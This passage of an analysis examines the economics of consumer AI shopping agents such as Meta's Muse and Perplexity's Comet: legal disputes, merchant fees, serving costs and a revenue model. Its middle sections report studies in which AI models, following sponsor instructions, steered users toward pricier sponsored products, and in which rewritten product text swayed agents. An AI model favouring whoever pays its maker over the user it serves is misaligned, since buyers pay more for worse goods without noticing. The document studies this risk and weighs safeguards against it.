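The decision depended on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, Comet takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions about where to click. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the person here was the user and the assistant was only her tool. They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts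 Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), warns AI companies not to read too much into this decision. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they left open what would happen if an AI company's own servers contacted the shop. Muse may be such a case, because Azhar describes each user's Muse as running on a private virtual machine in Meta's cloud. When it opens a shop's website, the request presumably comes from Meta's computers, so the argument that worked for Perplexity might not work for Meta.

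Shops can also resist agents in other ways. Amazon, for example, can still ban them in its terms of service, sue for breach of contract, and use software that detects and blocks them.

### Who can afford to refuse

The vacuum cleaner shop makes $41.90 on a direct sale and $35.90 on a sale through an agent. Suppose 100 of its customers start using agents. If the shop works with the agents and gets all 100 sales, it makes $3,590. It makes more by refusing only if at least 86 of the 100 still buy from its own website.

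Amazon might expect to benefit from refusing to sell through AI agents, because people think of it first, many pay for Prime, and every visitor sees its adverts. A small shop can't expect the same, because its customers would buy from another shop that the agent recommends. Small merchants as a group might be better off if they all refused, but each has a strong reason to start selling through agents before its rivals do.

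It is also hard for shops to keep agents out. An agent running in the customer's own browser can look almost exactly like the customer, and a shop that blocks too aggressively will turn away people trying to buy.

A merchant that fails to keep an AI agent out still owes no fee unless it has agreed to one. Perplexity won the right to keep shopping at Amazon for its users, but the ruling doesn't entitle it to a share of the sales. The easiest way for an AI company to persuade merchants to agree to fees is to send more customers to those that pay.

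### Whose side the agent is on

That possibility worries Azhar. He likes agents, and his own has booked a restaurant for him and obtained a refund for a faulty cable. But he buys flights directly from airlines, and Meta earns money from a deal with Expedia. "The butler's loyalty can't be in two places," he writes, and he expects it to go to whoever pays. His second example, Hotels.com, works less well because Expedia owns it.

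Suppose the best vacuum cleaner for the man with the dog costs $180 at a shop that pays Meta nothing, while a slightly worse one costs $200 at a shop that pays 3%. If Muse picks the second, Meta earns $6 and the man pays $20 more for a worse vacuum cleaner. He is unlikely to notice, because he used an agent to avoid comparing vacuum cleaners himself. The incentive is larger for hotels, where a 15% fee would earn Meta $30 on a $200 booking.

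Meta would be foolish to have Muse overcharge people blatantly. If they found out, many would move to another agent, and Meta would lose years of fees to gain a few dollars. That risk protects buyers from large, obvious overcharging, but it protects them much less from an agent that picks the shop that pays Meta whenever two products are almost equally good.

People who shop without an agent don't get impartial advice either. Amazon puts sponsored products at the top of its results, and booking sites have long given better positions to hotels that pay them more. A slightly biased agent could still leave buyers better off if it checks 20 shops instead of one.

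### Experiments on what agents choose

In 2025 Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked several leading AI models to buy things from it. They randomly changed the products' order, prices, ratings and labels. The models preferred cheaper and better-rated goods, as people do, but a product's position on the page also affected their choices, and different models favoured different positions. The models tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the shop endorsed. When the researchers let another AI rewrite a product's description, the product's sales sometimes rose substantially.

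So a seller may be able to influence an agent without paying the company that makes it, and what works on one model may fail on another. The same year, researchers at Microsoft simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents were far more likely to accept the first offer they received than a better one that came later. If real agents behave this way, businesses will compete to reply quickly and have less reason to offer a good price.

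Neither experiment gave the agent's maker a stake in the sale. In 2026, Addison Wu and colleagues at Princeton tested the effect of such a stake by giving chatbots instructions that favoured a sponsor's products. Most of the models put the company's interest ahead of the user's in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much. The result shows that a company could introduce such a bias with a few sentences, and that the models' training wouldn't reliably stop it. Because the models were following instructions, it doesn't show that Meta's or OpenAI's agents do this now.

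### Possible safeguards

A label disclosing the agent maker's commission is the cheapest safeguard, but probably a weak one. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly change what people chose. Labels should work even less well when the agent chooses and the buyer only approves the choice.

If an AI company charged every merchant the same rate, it would have no reason to favor one paying shop over another, but it would still earn more from more expensive products and nothing from shops that don't pay. The company could also hide the fees from the part of the system that picks the product. Outside auditors could check this by giving the agent the same thousand requests with and without fee information and comparing what it buys.

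Other proposals deal with the incentive itself. A project by Consumer Reports and Stanford University argues that agents should be loyal to their users, much as lawyers must be to clients. Britain took a stricter approach to financial advice in 2013, banning commissions on the investment products advisers recommend, so clients have to pay for the advice themselves. Azhar notes that Apple could offer an agent without needing referral fees, because it already makes its money from expensive phones.

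The strongest safeguards would also make fees harder to collect. If Muse recommends the best vacuum cleaner whether or not the shop pays, the shop gets the sale without paying and has little reason to sign up. Meta would have to give merchants another reason to pay, such as orders that go through faster and fail less often.

Even that can bring the bias back. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said ChatGPT would not favour products that offered it. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each one offered Instant Checkout, along with price and availability. OpenAI said this gave users a better experience. That may well have been true, but shops that offered Instant Checkout, and so paid OpenAI's fee, still had a better chance of getting the sale.

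## What it costs to serve users, and the figures at which consumer AI would win

Consumer AI makes a profit only if fees, adverts and subscriptions bring in more than the company spends on computing. An agent that earns a $6 fee on a vacuum cleaner used computing to find it, and may also have sorted its owner's email for a month without earning anything.

### Why an answer costs more than a page

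ChatGPT has to calculate a new answer to each question, whereas Instagram mostly ranks and sends out photos and videos that already exist. ChatGPT produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a calculation with billions of numbers inside the model. The cost of this computing, which AI companies call inference cost, rises with the length of the answer and the size of the model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use* warns that each new user can set off dozens or hundreds of costly computations a day, though the average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 sent only three or four messages a day.

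Meta's costs provide a benchmark for social media. Meta (2026) reported a cost of revenue of $11.3 billion for the second quarter, which covers its data centres and some other expenses. At that rate, each of its 3.6 billion daily users costs about $12.60 a year and brings in about $67 in revenue. MBI Deep Dives estimates that a daily user sees more than 30,000 adverts a year, so Meta spends roughly 0.04 cents per advert.

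ChatGPT's free users cost less than that per year, but only because they do much less. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4 billion on free users. ChatGPT's weekly audience averaged perhaps 600 million that year, so each free user cost about $7. At 1,300 messages a year, that is about half a cent per message, more than ten times what Meta spends per advert. Rijo (2026) likewise puts the cost of an answer at under a cent in *Explaining inference cost*.

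*The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*, by beyond10x, cites a Sacra projection that OpenAI's inference will cost $14.1 billion in 2026, including about $4.8 billion for the free tier. ChatGPT's adverts have recently been bringing in $2 billion to $3 billion a year, enough to cover between 40% and 60% of the free tier's projected cost.

Adverts could soon cover the cost of serving chat users. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). At those prices, an answer that takes 2,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing costs a tenth of a cent, and a year of messages costs $1.30, less than ChatGPT already earns per user from adverts. Web searches, images and long documents cost more,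 and OpenAI's prices aren't the same as its costs. But the numbers fit the prediction in Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies* (2025) that the cost of an ordinary query would fall close to zero and adverts would make chatbots very profitable.

### Why an agent costs so much more

An agent has to read a lot to complete a task. Suppose it takes 20 steps to find and order a vacuum cleaner, and each step adds a 10,000-token page. The model rereads everything it has seen at every step, so it reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. The total is 2.1 million tokens, compared with 2,500 for the chat answer above. Companies can store some of the earlier work and reuse it cheaply, so the cost rises by much less than the token count. Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many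 tokens per task as a chatbot, which seems low for shopping.

An always-on agent also runs when nobody has asked it for anything. One that checks an inbox every three hours does so 2,920 times a year, more than twice as often as the average ChatGPT user sends a message.

An assistant also needs a computer to work on. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says each user gets a virtual machine with its own browser. A virtual machine is a private computer simulated inside a larger one. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) describes one with two virtual processors and about 8 gigabytes of memory, roughly equivalent to a cheap laptop. The machine doesn't run all the time, and the AI model runs elsewhere on shared chips.

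In the most detailed public estimate, Morgan Stanley calculated that serving a Muse user costs between $3 and $130 a month, with a base case of $37, or $445 a year, according to 董 in *用户增速骤降62%，摩根士丹利测算Muse每用户月成本最高130美元*. The base case is more than six times what Meta's apps earn from the average user worldwide. At that rate, serving a billion people would cost $445 billion a year, far more than Meta's entire revenue.

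Morgan Stanley's base case is probably too high for a typical user. It assumes that people use 25% of their weekly token allowance (李, *发布23天引爆消费级Agent！大摩深度解读“Muse 6大焦点问题”*). Muse's free plan allows up to 100 million tokens a week (UncoverAlpha, an investment newsletter, gives the same figure), so a quarter of that would cover about 12 vacuum-cleaner errands a week. Few people have that much for an agent to do. The base case also assumes that Meta rents all its virtual machines at Amazon's list prices, although Meta owns most of its computers. But even the low end of $3 a month is $36 a year, several times what a free ChatGPT user costs.

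The virtual machines are a smaller problem than the AI chips. Morgan Stanley calculated that if a billion daily users each used a machine for three hours a day, an average of 125 million would be running at once. Doubling that for the busiest hours and adding a 20% reserve gives 300 million, and the processors Meta bought in 2026 could run about 321 million. Meta needs many of those processors for its other apps, but it could plausibly host that many agents.

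Subscriptions don't solve the problem if subscribers use what they pay for. Muse's $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week. Morgan Stanley's base case implies a cost of no more than 34 cents per million tokens, and at that rate, serving less than 3% of a month's allowance would use up the $20. SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions until it hit the weekly limits, and found that a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). Subscriptions can still make money because most subscribers come nowhere near their limits, but agents could raise usage by working while their owners sleep.

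### What else the chips could be doing

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, found the new prices OpenAI announced alongside Dots more revealing than Dots themselves. Computing power is scarce, and a company can't sell what it gives to free users.

Thompson's April article in Stratechery, *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, argues that the real cost of an AI answer is the other work the chips could have done, which economists call an opportunity cost. A factory has to buy more material for each extra product, but a company that already owns AI chips pays little more than electricity for each extra answer, and it will keep the chips busy in any case. His example is Microsoft, which missed investors' expectations for its cloud business because it had kept chips for its own Copilot products and research. Its finance chief said cloud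 growth would have been above 40% if all the new chips had gone to customers.

By this reasoning, ChatGPT's popularity is partly a burden. OpenAI's free tier uses about $4.8 billion of computing in 2026. Anthropic spends 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, and at that ratio the same computing would support about $8.3 billion of sales to firms. ChatGPT's adverts will probably bring in less than $1 billion this year. So OpenAI may be giving up more than $7 billion of revenue to serve people who don't pay, if firms would buy all that capacity at current prices.

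MBI Deep Dives called free users "baggage", while admitting that anyone would badly want to have them. OpenAI could save money by answering them with an old model, since a model from early 2026 will be very cheap to run by 2028. But Google and perhaps Meta can afford to offer free users something better, and if they do, ChatGPT would stop growing. MBI Deep Dives expected it to become clear within six to 12 months whether OpenAI could earn enough from free users to keep pursuing them. In a December message to staff, Brockman put revenue ahead of user numbers, which suggests that OpenAI isn't willing to wait much longer.

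Serving free users is less of a burden than it looks, because the free tier is also how OpenAI finds subscribers. Their number rose from about 35 million in July 2025 to more than 100 million in the autumn of 2026, and serving free users over those 15 months cost perhaps $6 billion. That is about $90 for each extra subscriber, which is less than a subscriber pays in six months. Some would have subscribed without trying the free version and others will cancel, but many companies would gladly pay that much to win a customer.

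Thompson thought Meta was in a better position. It had no enterprise or cloud business in April, so he argued that serving consumers "comes with no opportunity costs". But Meta could have rented its chips to someone else, so there was some opportunity cost even then. In July, Zuckerberg told investors that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*. He said Meta preferred to use its computing power for its own products because the margins were higher. Meta's new enterprise platform now also competes with Muse for chips.

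Agents may be able to use chips when nobody else wants them. In his May article *The Inference Shift*, Thompson argued that speed won't matter when no human is waiting for the result. If Muse plans someone's holiday at 3 a.m., when office workers are asleep, the opportunity cost is close to zero. Work like that could also run on slower, cheaper chips. Being able to delay the work helps less with shopping, since people who ask for a vacuum cleaner usually want to see options right away.

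The opportunity cost should shrink once companies have built enough data centres, but the ordinary cost of running an agent will remain. Meta will then need Muse to become much more efficient.

### Can Muse become ten times more efficient?

In October, Zuckerberg forecast that Muse would use computing more than ten times as efficiently within a year. Meta is building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion people, according to 东方财富网's translation of the call. Zuckerberg expected Muse to make money once its revenue had grown, and to become very profitable within several years if efficiency kept improving quickly. He said a smaller, more efficient model as capable as Muse Wonder was coming soon.

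Measured price falls make the forecast plausible. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

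These numbers measure what customers pay, so part of the fall may come from companies accepting thinner margins. They also cover test questions, while an agent uses much of its computing to open web pages and recover from mistakes. That extra work gives Meta more to improve, especially since Zuckerberg said Muse went from idea to finished product in about eight months, and software built that quickly is usually inefficient. If Meta cut the vacuum-cleaner errand from 20 steps to 10, token use would fall by almost three-quarters, from 2.1 million to 550,000, without a better model or chip.

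Gartner expects the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, which is a tenfold improvement in five years instead of one. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Gartner holds the size of the model fixed, while much of the progress that Epoch AI measured came from small models becoming able to do what only large ones could do before. Meta plans to use that method for Muse.

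A bigger doubt is whether Muse will keep doing the same work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, so better results cost more each time someone uses the model. He estimates that this kind of training needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the moment of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate is thin and that the cost of any given ability is still falling fast.

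Both can be right, because ordering a vacuum cleaner will get cheaper, but once agents can do that reliably, people will ask them to renovate a kitchen. If Meta's cost per token falls tenfold and people use Muse no more than before, Morgan Stanley's figure of $445 per user per year falls to about $45. If they use five times as many tokens, it falls to about $220, and if they use ten times as many, it stays at $445.

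Meta has some control over this because it can lower the free allowance or give free users a smaller model. Only a minority would notice a limit that still allows several errands a week. The main difficulty, which MBI Deep Dives also identified for OpenAI, is that a rival could offer a more generous allowance and take Muse's most active users, who are probably also the ones who buy the most.

### A simple model of the consumer business

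The contribution of a business is what remains after the cost of serving its customers. It has to pay for research, training, staff and marketing before there is any profit. For consumer AI it is:

Yearly consumer contribution = U × [s·p + (1 − s)·a + g·t − c]

Here U is the number of users, s the share who pay, p the yearly price and a the advertising revenue from each free user. The average user buys goods worth g through an agent each year, the AI company collects a fee at the rate t, and each user costs c to serve. For enterprise AI, the contribution is revenue multiplied by the margin after serving costs.

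The cases below imagine the whole consumer market a few years from now, with each person counted once.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (U) | 1.5bn | 2bn | 2.5bn |
| Paying share (s) | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Yearly price (p) | $150 | $190 | $240 |
| Adverts per free user (a) | $3 | $15 | $36 |
| Purchases per user (g) | $50 | $300 | $800 |
| Fee rate (t) | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Cost per user (c) | $45 | $20 | $10 |
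| **Revenue per user** | $12 | $44 | $120 |
| **Contribution** | −$50bn | $48bn | $276bn |

Several inputs are based on existing products. ChatGPT's paying share was 5% in mid-2025 and is now about 8%, and its subscribers pay about $190 a year on average. The $240 is the annual price of ChatGPT Plus. Advertising revenue ranges from roughly what ChatGPT earned per user on Cyber Monday to the $36 that OpenAI projects for 2030. The fee rates range from a typical affiliate commission to the lower end of what Amazon charges outside sellers. The $45 cost is Morgan Stanley's base case after a tenfold gain in efficiency. The purchases, user numbers and the two lower costs are hypothetical.

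In the middle case, each user brings in $15.20 from subscriptions, $13.80 from adverts and $15 from fees, for a total of $44. Serving each user costs $20, which leaves $24 per user, or $48 billion across 2 billion users.

In the low case, any company would soon replace the agent with a chatbot for free users. If that cut the cost to $5 a user and nothing else changed, the $50 billion loss would become a contribution of about $10 billion. The high case is too optimistic, because it requires agents to handle $2 trillion of purchases a year, close to a third of what the world now spends with online retailers.

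OpenAI and Anthropic together have a revenue run rate of roughly $90 billion from organisations. At a 50% margin, that gives a contribution of about $45 billion, close to the middle consumer case. The true margin is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues report that Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40% in late 2025, and its margin has probably improved since.

But the consumer figure is for a future business, and enterprise AI will have grown by then too. If enterprise revenue stays at $90 billion and a price war cuts the margin to 40%, the contribution is $36 billion. With revenue of $200 billion and a 50% margin, it is $100 billion, and with $400 billion and 60%, it is $240 billion. These inputs are hypothetical, but $200 billion is a modest assumption for a business whose largest company grew twelvefold in a year.

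Consumer AI wins if both markets reach their best cases, or if consumer AI reaches its middle case and enterprise AI stalls. If both reach their middle cases, enterprise AI contributes about twice as much.

### How much each user would have to bring in

Consumer AI matches enterprise AI when its revenue per user equals the cost of serving a user plus the enterprise contribution divided by the number of consumer users. With 2 billion users and an enterprise contribution of $100 billion, the contribution works out to $50 per user. If serving each user costs $20, consumer AI needs $70 in revenue per user.

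| Yearly cost per user | To match enterprise AI today ($45bn) | To match $100bn | To match $240bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $33 | $60 | $130 |
| $20 | $43 | $70 | $140 |
| $45 | $68 | $95 | $165 |
| $445 | $468 | $495 | $565 |

ChatGPT now earns about $20 a year per weekly user, while Meta's apps, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earn about $70 per daily user. To beat an enterprise market of $200 billion, consumer AI would have to earn as much per person as Meta's apps do, from more than half as many people as use them. That is possible, but Meta took about two decades to reach that level.

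Efficiency matters because if an agent costs $445 a year, as in the bottom row, even the several hundred dollars that Meta earns from each American user might not cover it.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its low or high value.

| Input changed | Contribution at its low-case value | Contribution at its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
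| Purchases per user | $23bn | $98bn |
| Cost per user | −$2bn | $68bn |
| Adverts per free user | $26bn | $87bn |
| Fee rate | $36bn | $66bn |
| Users | $36bn | $60bn |
| Paying share | $38bn | $55bn |
| Yearly price | $42bn | $56bn |

Purchases could do the most to put consumer AI ahead. Together with the fee rate, they move the contribution from $21 billion to $146 billion. Subscriptions matter little, even though they supply most of OpenAI's consumer revenue today. The number of users matters less than companies' announcements suggest, because another 500 million users add only $12 billion.

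Cost is the only input that turns the middle case into a loss by itself. It is also more uncertain than the table shows, because even the $45 figure assumes that Zuckerberg's forecast comes true. At today's estimated cost of $445 per user, the middle case would lose about $800 billion a year, so no company would offer such an agent free to 2 billion people.

Purchase fees can more than cover the agent's work on a sale, which helps the consumer case. At 34 cents per million tokens, the vacuum-cleaner errand costs about 70 cents, and a 3% fee on a $200 order brings in $6, so Meta could pay for eight such errands with one sale. It loses money on work that never leads to a purchase, such as sorting email and planning meals, which is also much of what makes people open the app every day. If a quarter of users place one $200 order a month, fees average $18 a year per user, less than the $45 that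 a user might cost even after a tenfold gain.

A company in that position can wait for computing to get cheaper, limit the unpaid work, or have its agent find more things for people to buy. The last option raises revenue fastest, but it is probably also the quickest way to make people stop trusting the agent.
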